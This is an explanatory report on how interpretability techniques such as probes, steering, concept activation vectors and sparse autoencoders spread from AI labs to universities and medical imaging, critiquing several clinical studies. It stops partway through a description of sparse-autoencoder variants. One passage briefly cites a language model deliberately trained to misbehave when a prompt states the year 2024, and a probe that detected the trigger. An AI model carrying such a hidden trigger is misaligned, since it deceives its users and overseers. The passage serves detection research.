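# How interpretability techniques spread from frontier AI laboratories to universities and applied fields

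## What is spreading, by what routes, and how each case is judged

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, while most other research measures its outputs. A neural network is a very long chain of arithmetic, and training on examples, rather than an engineer, sets the numbers in it. The people who build a model therefore know exactly how they trained it but often cannot tell why it gave a particular answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the subfield that studies the internal computations and tries to connect them to behaviour.

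A few companies did much of the best-known interpretability work. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei credits Chris Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to look inside AI systems, first at Google, then at OpenAI, and then at Anthropic, which Amodei runs and both men helped to found. Some of the techniques, however, have academic origins. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the sparse autoencoder, one of the laboratories' favourite tools, to decades of work on sparse coding in neuroscience and signal processing. It traces another, the probe, to papers on linguistic structure from the mid-2010s. What is spreading from laboratories to universities is therefore partly academic work that companies applied to far larger models and made famous.

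### Activations, layers, directions and probes

A network handles its input in stages, called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, does some arithmetic and passes on a new list. The list that a network computes at one layer for one input is an activation. (A language model computes one such list for every word or piece of a word.) Real activations run to thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the idea. Suppose that some sentence produces the activation

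h = (2, −1, 3).

A direction is another list of the same length, which researchers take to stand for a concept. Let v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) stand for "this text is about illness". To measure how strongly the concept is present, multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. This is the dot product:

h · v = (2 × 0.6) + (−1 × 0) + (3 × 0.8) = 1.2 + 0 + 2.4 = 3.6.

A second sentence, with activation (2, 4, −1), scores 1.2 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.4. If the first sentence was about pneumonia and the second about football, and hundreds of other sentences follow the same pattern, then v seems to detect illness fairly well.

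Researchers use directions rather than single neurons, the individual positions in the list, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction is a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues call it a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples in which networks store a concept along a curve or spread it over several interacting parts.

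*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the ways of finding a direction into two broad kinds, according to where the researcher starts. In concept-based work, the researcher picks a concept first and looks for the part of the network that matches it, usually with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a known property. A linear probe learns a direction and a cut-off. With the direction v and a cut-off of 2, the probe would label the pneumonia sentence "illness" (3.6 is above 2) and the football sentence "not illness" (0.4 is below). A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction found this way, by training a linear classifier to tell examples of a concept from random examples. The TCAV score built on it measures how often moving activations in that direction raises a class's output.

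Reverse engineering works in the opposite order, with the researcher first breaking the network into parts and then working out what each part does. One such method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. Researchers don't have to name the concepts in advance, but they do have to interpret the entries afterwards.

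Researchers can also change what a model does by adding a direction to the activation, or removing it, while the model runs. This is called steering. Adding 2v to h gives (3.2, −1, 4.6) and raises the illness score from 3.6 to 5.6. Subtracting 3.6v gives (−0.16, −1, 0.12) and lowers the score to zero, so the later layers receive an activation with no component along v. Anthropic gave the best-known public demonstration when it amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction in one of its Claude models, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

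### Why outsiders study open models

All of this arithmetic requires the activation, which a researcher can get only by running the network with access to its internal states. The researcher needs either the weights, which are the millions or billions of numbers that training has set, or a service that holds the weights and exposes the internal states. A commercial chatbot doesn't provide this access because it returns only text to the user.

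Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that a closed model is never sufficient for mechanistic interpretability. They knew of no closed model whose provider gives outsiders access to its internal states. A closed product is also hard to study because its output may reflect a hidden system prompt or a filter as much as the model itself, and because the company may change or retire the model, after which nobody can repeat the experiment.

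Open weights are model parameters that anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes access to models as a range. In its examples, users could only send requests to Anthropic's Claude 4, customers could also fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-5 (train it further for their own purposes), and anyone could download Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. "Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source" because developers who publish weights usually keep back the training data and code. Michaelov and colleagues rate open weights as only sometimes sufficient for mechanistic work, because a study of where a behaviour came from may need the training data or snapshots of the model taken during training. A few model families, such as Pythia and OLMo, supply those too.

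Laboratories can study their own flagship models in ways outsiders cannot. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features, the directions a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns, in Claude 3 Sonnet, and guesses that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts. Nobody outside the company can check the feature count on that model. Outsiders can train the same kind of tool on an open model and see whether it behaves similarly, which tests the method but not the original finding.

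### How a method travels

Techniques spread most visibly through writing. Papers present a method with its proofs, experiments and usually a paragraph on its limits. But much of this field's writing has bypassed journals, and blog posts have mattered as much as articles. Barez and colleagues colour-coded representative citations in their map of the field by whether the work was formally published.

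Code is also spreading. A newcomer needs weeks to implement a method from equations alone, but only an afternoon to apply it with a library. The transformers package lets researchers load many different models and read their internal states with the same few commands, and NNsight does the same for altering those states. Two shared services, the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and its European counterpart eDIF, run widely used open models for researchers who lack the hardware and give them free access to the internals. Some groups also publish pre-trained tools, such as SAEs, so users can skip training, the most expensive step.

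Open weights are one route, because a released model gives every group the same object to study. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists as one benefit of release that researchers with fewer resources can build on existing systems. Courses and tutorials teach the techniques. Barez and colleagues, for example, released notebooks that reproduce key findings from the methods they survey. Workshops bring together research communities that used to publish separately.

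Techniques also spread when researchers move, because they carry tacit knowledge that no paper records. Olah, who has worked at three companies, is the obvious example, but people also move between industry and other institutions. The paper by Sharkey and colleagues has authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, academics at MIT, Harvard and Melbourne, and staff of several nonprofits. According to a footnote, one author did his part before he joined Anthropic. Laboratories have reasons to encourage all this. In an essay that also advertises jobs at Anthropic, Amodei calls the subject a natural fit for academic and independent researchers, because many parts of it don't need a huge computing budget, and asks for many more of them to work on it.

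Some of these routes probably convey warnings better than others. A user who downloads a finished tool and calls one function may never see the limitations section that a careful reader of the paper would see.

### The Global South, and why China fits it badly

Global South is a loose name for the developing economies of Africa, Asia and Latin America. UN Trade and Development defines it by region as all of Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia (except Israel, Japan and South Korea), and Oceania (except Australia and New Zealand). This crude rule includes the United Arab Emirates, so the survey by Barez and colleagues counts as having a Global South author, because one of its senior advisers works at New York University's campus in Abu Dhabi.

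China is a much larger problem for the category "Global South". It falls on the southern side of the UN list, and its leaders have long presented it as part of the developing world. But it has frontier laboratories, meaning companies that build models near the leading edge, and at least one of them gives away weights that researchers in Europe and America can study. Methods and materials therefore move out of China as well as into it, unlike in the usual picture of the Global South, where countries have little computing power and receive models and methods made elsewhere. A total for "Global South interpretability" that includes China can also look healthy even if little of the work happens in countries such as Kenya or Bangladesh, so China needs separate treatment.

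### Five checks for reading a case

When a hospital group or a linguistics department adopts one of these methods, five checks help readers judge how strong a conclusion the result supports: a random baseline, repeats with different seeds, an intervention that tests cause, a comparison with a simpler method, and limits stated in the paper itself. Barez and colleagues propose a more elaborate evaluation scheme that overlaps with these checks, and they say it takes substantial resources to carry out in full.

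A random baseline matters because interpretability methods can return convincing explanations of a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead fish in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got "significant" brain responses from the standard analysis. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, a language model, with its weights set at random. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple probe of this network could still tell positive from negative more accurately than it should have. A plausible reason is that a network with random weights still passes along some information about which words went in.

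Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had already proposed a control for a related weakness, the probe's own capacity to memorise. Their method gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, trains the same probe on those labels, and subtracts the resulting accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. In an invented example, a probe with 95% accuracy on the real task and 90% on the random one has a "selectivity" of only 5 points, and most of its apparent success may come from memorisation. *Excess Separability* (2026) treats it as settled that probe accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control. The check also takes little compute, so a small compute budget is a weak reason to omit it. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, several suitable baselines require a single run of the model or less, and twenty random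 draws are enough for a test at the usual 5% level.

Repeats with different seeds matter because a finding that vanishes when the random starting numbers change belongs to the training run and tells us little about the model. The seed is the number that fixes those random choices. Barez and colleagues suggest running a method K times and averaging the agreement over every pair of runs:

stability = [1 / K(K − 1)] × Σ Align(Fᵢ, Fⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j,

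where Fᵢ is the set of features found in run i and Align measures how well two sets match. There are two things one could re-seed here, the tool and the network under study. Re-seeding the tool is usually affordable. Training a large language model several times over is not, so most studies can show at best that their result is stable for one particular model.

An intervention matters because a probe can detect information that the network carries but never uses. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) makes this precise by defining a probe's "mass" on each component of its direction as that component's squared weight divided by the sum of all the squared weights. If we treat the three positions of v as the components, the masses are 0.36, 0 and 0.64. If swapping the third number between pairs of inputs hardly changes the network's output, the third component is causally inert, and 64% of the probe's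 mass is what the paper calls dead weight, however accurate the probe is.

Steering is one such test, and removing the direction and looking for damage is another. Neither is conclusive. A network may have a second copy of the information, so that removing the first changes nothing. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) also complain in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that many interventions shift several behaviours at once, or work on one input and fail on a similar one. Some uses don't need the check. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to misbehave when its prompt gave the year as 2024. A simple probe ranked triggered prompts above harmless ones more than 99% of the time, which is enough for an alarm. Skipping the check becomes a problem when researchers present a detector as an explanation.

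A comparison with a simpler method matters because an elaborate technique is worth using only if it finds something the simpler one would miss. The simpler method may be a linear probe, a single neuron, or a classifier that uses only the surface wording of the text. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026), for example, cites evaluations in which features from sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat simple linear baselines on probing tasks.

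A paper's stated limits matter because the next user, often from another discipline, has no other way of knowing where the result stops holding. Lee and colleagues cite a "refusal" feature that researchers identified from chat-formatted text, which failed to carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text. A developer building a safety filter on that feature would need to know about this failure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state the scope of a claim plainly, including whether it is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which rival explanations have not been ruled out.

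A paper that skips a check may still be right, and exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses, can reasonably skip several. The checks show how far to trust a result before acting on it.

The cases in the following sections were chosen mostly because they are well documented or show a method being used somewhere new. They are not a random sample of the thousands of papers that use these techniques, so the share of these cases that lack a random baseline, for example, cannot be used to estimate the share in the literature as a whole.

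## Concept activation vectors in medicine

Google researchers tried concept activation vectors on a medical model in the paper that introduced them, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which they presented in 2018 at ICML, a large machine learning conference. They designed their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), so that people with little machine learning expertise could examine a trained network using whatever concepts they cared about, without retraining it. The method suits medicine because doctors already have names for the things that matter in a scan or a tissue slide, and hospitals often hold labelled examples of them. Heatmaps, the usual alternative, mark the pixels that influenced a prediction, but doctors have to guess what the network found there.

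The method spread quickly. In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, Nicolson (2024) counted more than 2,000 citations of the TCAV paper by October 2024. Nicolson also documented several ways concept vectors mislead, and some of these probably affect the medical results below.

### How TCAV works

Suppose a network grades photographs of the retina from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe disease), and a doctor wants to know whether microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, influence the network's grade 1 predictions.

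1. The doctor collects photographs that show microaneurysms and a second set of random photographs. The sets can be small: Kim and colleagues got a sensible answer in one test from 30 pictures per concept.
2. The network processes both sets, and the software records the activations at one chosen layer. Call the activation for a photograph x f(x).
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface. The CAV, v, is the vector of length 1 at right angles to that surface, pointing to the microaneurysm side.
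4. The software takes photographs of the class under study, here grade 1, and calculates for each one how fast the grade 1 output would rise if the activation moved a tiny distance along v.
5. The TCAV score is the share of those photographs for which the answer is positive.

Step 4 is a directional derivative. If h stands for the rest of the network, which turns the activation into the output for grade 1, then

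S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

The gradient ∇h lists how fast the output changes with each number in the activation, so S(x) is just a dot product. Step 5 is then

TCAV = (number of grade 1 photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of grade 1 photographs).

If v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), a photograph with gradient (0.5, 1, −0.1) gives S = 0.30 + 0 − 0.08 = 0.22, which is positive and counts toward the score. A photograph with gradient (0.1, 2, −0.2) gives S = 0.06 + 0 − 0.16 = −0.10 and doesn't count. If 73 of 100 photographs have a positive S, the TCAV score is 0.73. This means that for 73 of them, a small step in the "microaneurysm" direction would raise the grade 1 output by some amount, however tiny. It doesn't mean that microaneurysms explain 73% of the decision, or that 73 of the photographs contain any.

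### Why a score of 0.73 means nothing on its own

Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even if both sets are random. A single random direction often scores far from 0.5 because the gradients for images of one class tend to be similar, so moving in a given direction tends to change the class output the same way for most of them. If the gradients were identical, every direction would score exactly 0 or 1. Five random directions might well score 0.91, 0.12, 0.78, 0.64 and 0.05. Their average is 0.5, but three of the five would look like a finding to anyone who ran the analysis once, and 0.73 is well within their range.

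Kim and colleagues therefore retrained the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a different random batch. They kept a concept only if a two-sided t-test showed that its average score differed from 0.5, with the significance threshold halved to allow for multiple tests. In ordinary photographs, this test removed a "dotted" concept that had scored highly for zebras at one layer. Nicolson describes a version that compares the concept's scores with those of CAVs trained on random images, which avoids assuming that chance scores average 0.5. Both tests are easy to pass, because with 500 runs even an average of 0.52 can be statistically significant.

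Some of the instability arises because the original method counts only whether S(x) is positive, not how large it is. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, point out that when a concept hardly matters to a class, S(x) stays near zero and tiny changes in the CAV can change its sign. Collecting more examples doesn't fix this. The CAV's variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N for N examples, but the result stays close to random. They replace the yes-or-no count with Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and α sets how steep it is. With α = 10, an S of 0.22 contributes 0.99 and an S of 0.001 contributes 0.504, whereas the original method counts both as 1. They also argue for training one CAV on all the examples instead of the usual practice of splitting them among many. The medical studies described here all predate α-TCAV.

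### Retinas and breast tumours

The first medical demonstration concerned diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease of the retina that can blind people with diabetes. At grade 4, TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors use to diagnose that grade and low for an unrelated sign. At grade 1, the score was also fairly high for a kind of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade. This was consistent with the model's known tendency to grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor consulted by Kim and colleagues said she would like to have the model give less weight to those aneurysms at grade 1.

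The debugging example is appealing, but nobody changed the model or the photographs to see whether the error went away. The paper has better evidence from ordinary pictures. Kim and colleagues trained networks on images of cabs and cucumbers with printed captions, some of them wrong, then removed the captions to see which networks had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. When fifty people looked at heatmaps from two of the networks, they correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

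Google's next large medical use of concept activation vectors was in breast cancer. Pathologists normally stain tumour tissue separately for each of three proteins that guide treatment: the oestrogen receptor (ER), the progesterone receptor (PR) and HER2. In *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning* (2021), Gamble, Jaroensri and colleagues trained a network for each protein to predict its status from the routine pink-and-purple slide alone. On whole slides, the networks' AUC was 0.86 for ER, 0.75 for PR and 0.60 for HER2. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5.

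Breast pathologists helped choose six concepts: high-grade cancer, low-grade cancer, lobular cancer, cancer confined to the ducts, scar-like changes around the tumour, and immune cells within it. The team sampled at least 100 small image patches per concept and ten sets of 500 random patches, trained 20 classifiers at one late layer, and scored 500 patches of each known receptor status. ER-positive predictions were associated with the low-grade concept, and ER-negative predictions with the immune-cell concept. HER2-negative predictions were associated with the low-grade and lobular concepts. Most of these associations agree with what pathologists already knew.

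The study used random patches as its "control", but only as negative examples when training classifiers to recognize each concept. A random baseline would require training CAVs on random patches alone and reporting their scores, and the main text includes no such scores. Its error bars show that 20 repeats agreed with each other, but repeats of a misleading direction can also agree. The HER2 results also need careful interpretation because TCAV describes the network, not the disease. A network that barely beats guessing on whole slides can still respond consistently to low-grade tissue.

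### Brain waves and heartbeats

The most careful of these studies outside Google came from Münster and RWTH Aachen in Germany. In *Concept-based AI interpretability in physiological time-series data*, Brenner, Knispel and colleagues (2024) trained a network to separate normal from abnormal electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. They used public recordings from Temple University Hospital, and the network reached 85.1% accuracy, close to the best published results.

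Researchers can find pictures of stripes with an image search, but they have no equivalent source for examples of brain-wave concepts, so the team made its own in three ways. They cut out events that specialists had marked, such as the spikes and periodic discharges of epilepsy. They represented frequency bands with filtered recordings and, separately, with simulated sine waves. They also sorted recordings by the patient's age and sex. For every concept, they drew 100 random resamplings, tested the last four layers, and used a t-test to compare the scores with those of random control concepts.

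All three epileptic patterns scored significantly at all four layers. Eye movements, electrical artefacts and background activity mostly did not, as a neurologist would hope. The team then repeated the test on the same network with concept examples from 45 patients at their own hospital, and spikes and sharp waves again scored significantly at every layer.

Brenner and colleagues also found that the "elderly" concept scored significantly in the earlier layers and "young" peaked in the last one, which could mean that the network had learned an age imbalance in its training data. But the classifiers used to derive those CAVs did little better than chance at telling the age groups apart, so the vectors may not have represented age at all. Brenner and colleagues recommend checking first that a concept is separable, for example by shuffling the labels and seeing whether accuracy falls. They also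 ran relative TCAV, a variant from the original paper that contrasts concepts with each other instead of with random data. Slow delta waves, which had been significant when compared with random recordings, no longer were, and some faster frequencies started to score high, so the results depended on what each concept was compared with.

AiTiALVSD, a commercial product made by the South Korean company Medical AI, analyses electrocardiograms (ECGs) for signs that the heart's main pumping chamber is weak. In *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) evaluated it on 681 patients from one hospital, using data originally gathered to support regulatory approval, and reported an AUC of 0.971. They built nine concepts from a public ECG collection and tested them at each of the network's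 four main blocks. Left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, scored 0.984 in the first block (95% confidence interval 0.978 to 0.990), and atrial fibrillation scored 0.974. They concluded that the model relies on features cardiologists would recognise.

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. All nine concepts were known risk signs for heart failure. None represented the patient's sex, a recording fault or a harmless variation in the heartbeat, so the test could confirm agreement with cardiologists but was unlikely to expose a shortcut. The random control was also incomplete. Lee, Jang and colleagues describe random features as unimportant in the first and last blocks, but don't say this of the two blocks in between. The tight confidence interval shows only that repeated runs gave similar scores, not that the vector represents only left bundle branch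 block.

### The instruments that TCAV missed

The clearest failure appears in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (Storås, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025), an endoscopy study from Oslo with partners in Berlin and several hospitals. The researchers found it because they did not rely on TCAV alone. They trained a network to label images of the digestive tract normal or abnormal, and it was right on 95.3% of held-out test images and 88.0% of images from other datasets. They then examined two concepts, polyps (growths that can become cancer) and medical instruments. Polyps should affect the network's label, but instruments should not, because they appear in both normal and abnormal images.

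As expected, the polyp concept's TCAV score was 1 for the abnormal class and 0 for the normal class in all 20 pairs of image sets, and the instrument concept was not significant. A second method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), traces a prediction back through individual channels of the network. Unlike TCAV, it showed instruments counting in favour of "normal".

To find out which was right, Storås and colleagues cut instruments out of some images and pasted them into others that had none. Accuracy on abnormal images fell from 94.3% to 78.3%, while accuracy on normal images rose slightly, from 94.9% to 96.7%. The network had learned to treat an instrument as a sign of health. A clinician relying on it could miss a polyp because a tool was in view, and TCAV had given no warning. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the two methods disagree over the normal or the abnormal class, but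 the pasted instruments pushed predictions towards "normal" in both.)

Storås and colleagues suggest that a linear classifier may have estimated the instrument direction badly, and that CRP analyzes single channels while TCAV combines all of them. The choice of layer probably mattered too, because they tested the last convolutional layer, and in a standard network of this type only an average and one weighted sum come after it. The gradient is then the same for every image, so any single CAV must score exactly 0 or 1. The perfect polyp score therefore reflects agreement among 20 CAVs, not among dozens of patients' images. For instruments, the sign presumably varied from one CAV to the next. Such a non-significant result is inconclusive, but it is easy to misread as evidence that the network ignores instruments.

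Five experienced gastroenterologists also reviewed the explanations. Three liked the TCAV scores and two did not. The scores broadly matched what the doctors expected, which is a little worrying because the plot they were reviewing had missed the shortcut. One of the five wanted no explanations during a procedure. Nicolson cites interviews with 21 pathologists who preferred general information about a model's strengths and weaknesses to explanations of single cases. TCAV comes closer to offering that general information.

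### Which checks each study did

The five checks from the previous section separate these studies fairly well. The table counts only studies that changed an input or the network and observed the effect on the prediction. TCAV's derivative is already a tiny intervention on the activation, but it is excluded because every study would otherwise qualify.

| Study | Random baseline | Repeats | Intervention | Simpler method | Stated limits of TCAV |
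|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, retina | Yes, test against 0.5 | Typically 500 CAVs, one network | None on retinas | None on retinas | Warns of meaningless CAVs |
| Gamble and colleagues, breast | Partial: random patches as negatives only | 20 CAVs, one network per protein | None | Heatmaps and clustering alongside, no contest | None; limits concern the data |
| Brenner and colleagues, EEG | Yes | 100 resamplings, one network | None | None run side by side | Yes, at length |
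| Lee, Jang and colleagues, ECG | Partial: two of four blocks | Repeated CAVs, one network | Noise and swapped leads, but no concept changed | Two example heatmaps | No explanation of single patients |
| Storås and colleagues, endoscopy | Partial: significance test over 20 pairs | 20 pairs, one network | Yes, pasted instruments | Heatmaps, compared by doctors' opinions | Yes |

Every group repeated the CAV step, which takes little compute, but none retrained the network to check whether the same concepts would matter again. Only one group edited the images to test a concept, and that test uncovered the problem. It required only some cutting and pasting and another run of the model.

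### How concept vectors mislead

Researchers can't easily tell whether a TCAV score for a hospital model is wrong, because nobody knows what the model uses. Nicolson avoided this problem with Elements, a synthetic dataset of simple shapes whose colours, textures and positions he could control. A network that classifies these images perfectly must be using the rules he set. The work also appeared as a journal paper, *Explaining Explainability* (2024), which identifies three problems with CAVs: they differ between layers, mix concepts together and can depend on position.

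**Layers.** One might hope that the "striped" vectors at two layers are the same concept in different coordinates. Nicolson calls them consistent if pushing the activation along the first vector has the same effect downstream as pushing along the second:

g(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂ for every input,

where a₁ and a₂ are the activations at the two layers and g is the part of the network between them. He proves that this can hold only if g has a very unusual form, a linear function plus one that repeats with period v₁. A small example shows the difficulty. Many layers replace negative numbers with zero. Raise −1 by 0.5 and the next layer still gets 0, but raise 1 by 0.5 and it gets 1.5 instead of 1. No single v₂ can match both changes.

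Scores for the same concept can contradict each other between layers. For one class of Elements images, the "cross" concept appeared to have a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although classifiers could detect shapes at every layer with over 93% accuracy. In a network trained on ordinary photographs, stripes seemed to matter for tigers at a late layer but not at earlier ones. Nicolson recommends testing several layers. The EEG and ECG studies did this, but the breast and endoscopy studies did not. But testing several layers doesn't settle how to compare them. Lee, Jang and colleagues picked the ECG network's first block for further analysis because most of their concepts scored highest there, and then sorted patients into five groups using its activations. If each block encodes a different version of "atrial fibrillation", a higher score doesn't make one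 block's version more medically accurate than another's.

Concepts can be entangled, so a vector labelled "red" may also represent "triangle" if the two usually occur together. Nicolson trained a network on images where triangles were the only red shapes. One class depended only on stripes and triangles, but the red concept still got a high TCAV score for it. The network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so it was very unlikely to be relying on red. The high score came from the vector's overlap with "triangle".

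Medical concepts often occur together. The ECG study tested "conduction disorder" and "prolonged QT" as separate concepts, but left bundle branch block is a conduction disorder and tends to lengthen the QT interval, so the high scores for all three may reflect the same finding. A simple check is the cosine similarity between two CAVs, which equals their dot product when both vectors have length 1. Values near 1 mean that the vectors point in almost the same direction and that TCAV can't distinguish the two concepts.

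If the concept images mostly show stripes on the left, the CAV can represent "stripes on the left" rather than stripes in general. In the Elements dataset, for a class defined by striped triangles on the left, CAVs for stripes on the left scored high, while those for stripes on the right often scored no higher than random vectors. A radiologist who collects examples of a lung nodule mainly from one lung could run into the same problem. Nicolson's remedy is to reshape the CAV to match the layout of the image and plot its magnitude at each location. He also uses CAVs for specific positions to test whether a network treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears.

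Random images work as negative examples only if few of them contain the concept. Nicolson trained a skin-lesion classifier (AUC 0.91) and tested concepts that dermatologists use, following an earlier study whose data were not public. Many of those concepts are common in skin photographs, so the random images often contained them too. The resulting concept classifiers were right only 50–65% of the time, where chance is 50%. He got better vectors with images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept, but this changed what the vectors meant, and entanglement still left the explanations uninterpretable. He also reviewed earlier papers that used CAVs, including several on medical images, and listed many that should have checked for at least one of these problems.

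### Concepts that come in degrees

A standard CAV needs examples that either have the concept or lack it. But doctors often measure features on a continuous scale, such as the average area of the cell nuclei in a biopsy or how twisted a blood vessel is. To use TCAV, they would have to pick a cut-off, and a nucleus just above it would count the same as one three times the size.

Regression concept vectors avoid the cut-off. Mara Graziani and colleagues introduced them in 2018 for images of breast tissue. In place of the classifier they fit a linear regression that predicts the measurement from the activation. If mᵢ is the measured nuclear area in image i and aᵢ is its activation, the method finds the w and b that minimise

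Σ (mᵢ − w · aᵢ − b)².

The vector w, scaled to length 1, is the direction in which predicted nuclear area grows fastest, and the directional derivative is computed along it as before. R², the share of the variation in the measurement that the regression explains, helps show whether the direction is worth testing. If R² on new images is close to zero, the layer doesn't represent the measurement linearly, and the test isn't worth running. The other caveats still apply. For example, large nuclei often occur alongside irregular ones, and a regression can confuse size with irregularity as easily as a classifier can.

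### How common this is in cancer imaging

Concept methods get a lot of attention in research on explanations but remain a small part of medical practice. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, 2026) reviewed 371 studies published from 2017 to 2024 that used explainable AI on radiology images of cancer. Only 7 (1.9%) used models from a category consisting mainly of designs built around concepts, prototypes or causal structure. That figure doesn't measure the use of TCAV, which researchers apply to a finished network and which would belong among the 305 studies that added an explanation after training. Most of those used heatmaps or other visual methods (163) or scores for individual input features (111). The review also leaves out tissue slides and skin photographs, two areas where researchers have used concept vectors.

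Its figures on validation are probably more informative. Just over half the studies (193, or 52%) reported any check of their explanations. Of those, 104 relied mainly on the opinion of doctors or other users, and 10 on quantitative metrics, many of which measured the quality of the predictions instead of the explanations. Studies that used expert opinion usually asked whether an explanation looked reasonable. The endoscopy study shows that this check can miss problems, because the same model had both a plausible plot and a hidden shortcut.

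Even fewer studies shared code: 65 of the 371 (17.5%), although the rate rose from 15.8% for 2017–2023 to 19% in 2024. The EEG, ECG and endoscopy groups all put code online, so outsiders can rerun parts of their analyses. Only 45 studies (12.1%) reported connecting their model to a system that supports clinical decisions.

Brain imaging seems to have a similar problem. In *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) surveyed about 409 studies and concluded that researchers often choose interpretability methods without considering their caveats. For TCAV, at least, ignorance is hard to excuse, because the original paper has included a warning about meaningless CAVs and a test for catching them since 2017.

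## Sparse autoencoders and their known limits

Concept activation vectors can only find concepts that researchers already thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might find others, because they learn a dictionary of features first and researchers name the features afterwards.

Anyone who adopts the method needs to know whether those features are in the model or are partly a product of the tool. Since early 2025, researchers have tested this in several ways and found that the usual signs of success are weaker evidence than they look. Most of the tests came from outside the companies that made SAEs famous, from places such as the nonprofit EleutherAI, MIT, the University of Chicago and groups in Russia.

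### Superposition

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than there are numbers in its activation vector by using overlapping directions, one for each concept.

A list of two numbers has room for only two directions at right angles, such as d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1). Suppose a third concept is given the direction d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). If only concept 1 is present, with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, 0 and 0.6. The 0.6 is interference, because concept 3 isn't present, but the largest dot product still identifies the right concept. If all three concepts are present, each with strength 1, the activation is (1.6, 1.8). Many other combinations produce the same activation, so nobody can tell from it which combination is present.

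Superposition therefore works only if concepts are sparse, meaning that any one input involves few of them. Real activations also have much more room. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, an activation has 2,304 numbers, and two random directions of that length are almost at right angles (their cosine is typically about 0.02). A network could store tens of thousands of directions there with little interference. In symbols, the hypothesis is that

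h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ,

where h is the activation, the f's are the concept directions, m is much larger than the length of h, and most of the strengths a are zero. An SAE tries to recover the f's and a's from a large collection of h's.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature strengths, z, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get an approximation, ĥ, of the original activation:

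z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. In the original version σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small, on average, over the training activations:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets the balance between them. Without the penalty, an SAE could reconstruct each activation perfectly by copying it number by number, which wouldn't help explain it.

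Take the three directions from before as a finished dictionary, and the activation h = (3.2, 4.1). The dot products are 3.2, 4.1 and 5.2. Using all three as strengths gives ĥ = (6.32, 8.26), about twice the right size. Two other codes do much better (here λ = 0.1):

| Strengths z | Reconstruction ĥ | Squared error | Sum of strengths | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3.2, 4.1, 0) | (3.2, 4.1) | 0 | 7.3 | 0.73 |
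| (0, 0, 5.2) | (3.12, 4.16) | 0.01 | 5.2 | 0.53 |

The code with one feature has the lower loss even though it is slightly less accurate. If feature 3 responds to recipes, a researcher can read this activation as "recipe, strength 5.2".

The encoder still has to produce that code. With ReLU it can silence the two weaker features by subtracting 4.5 from every dot product, but this also shrinks the wanted strength from 5.2 to 0.7. Larger weights can partly compensate, while the penalty keeps pushing the strengths down. Two popular variants avoid the shrinkage:

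- TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1 the code is (0, 0, 5.2), and the loss needs no penalty term. BatchTopK applies the same limit across a whole batch of activations, so that a complicated one can use more features than a simple one.
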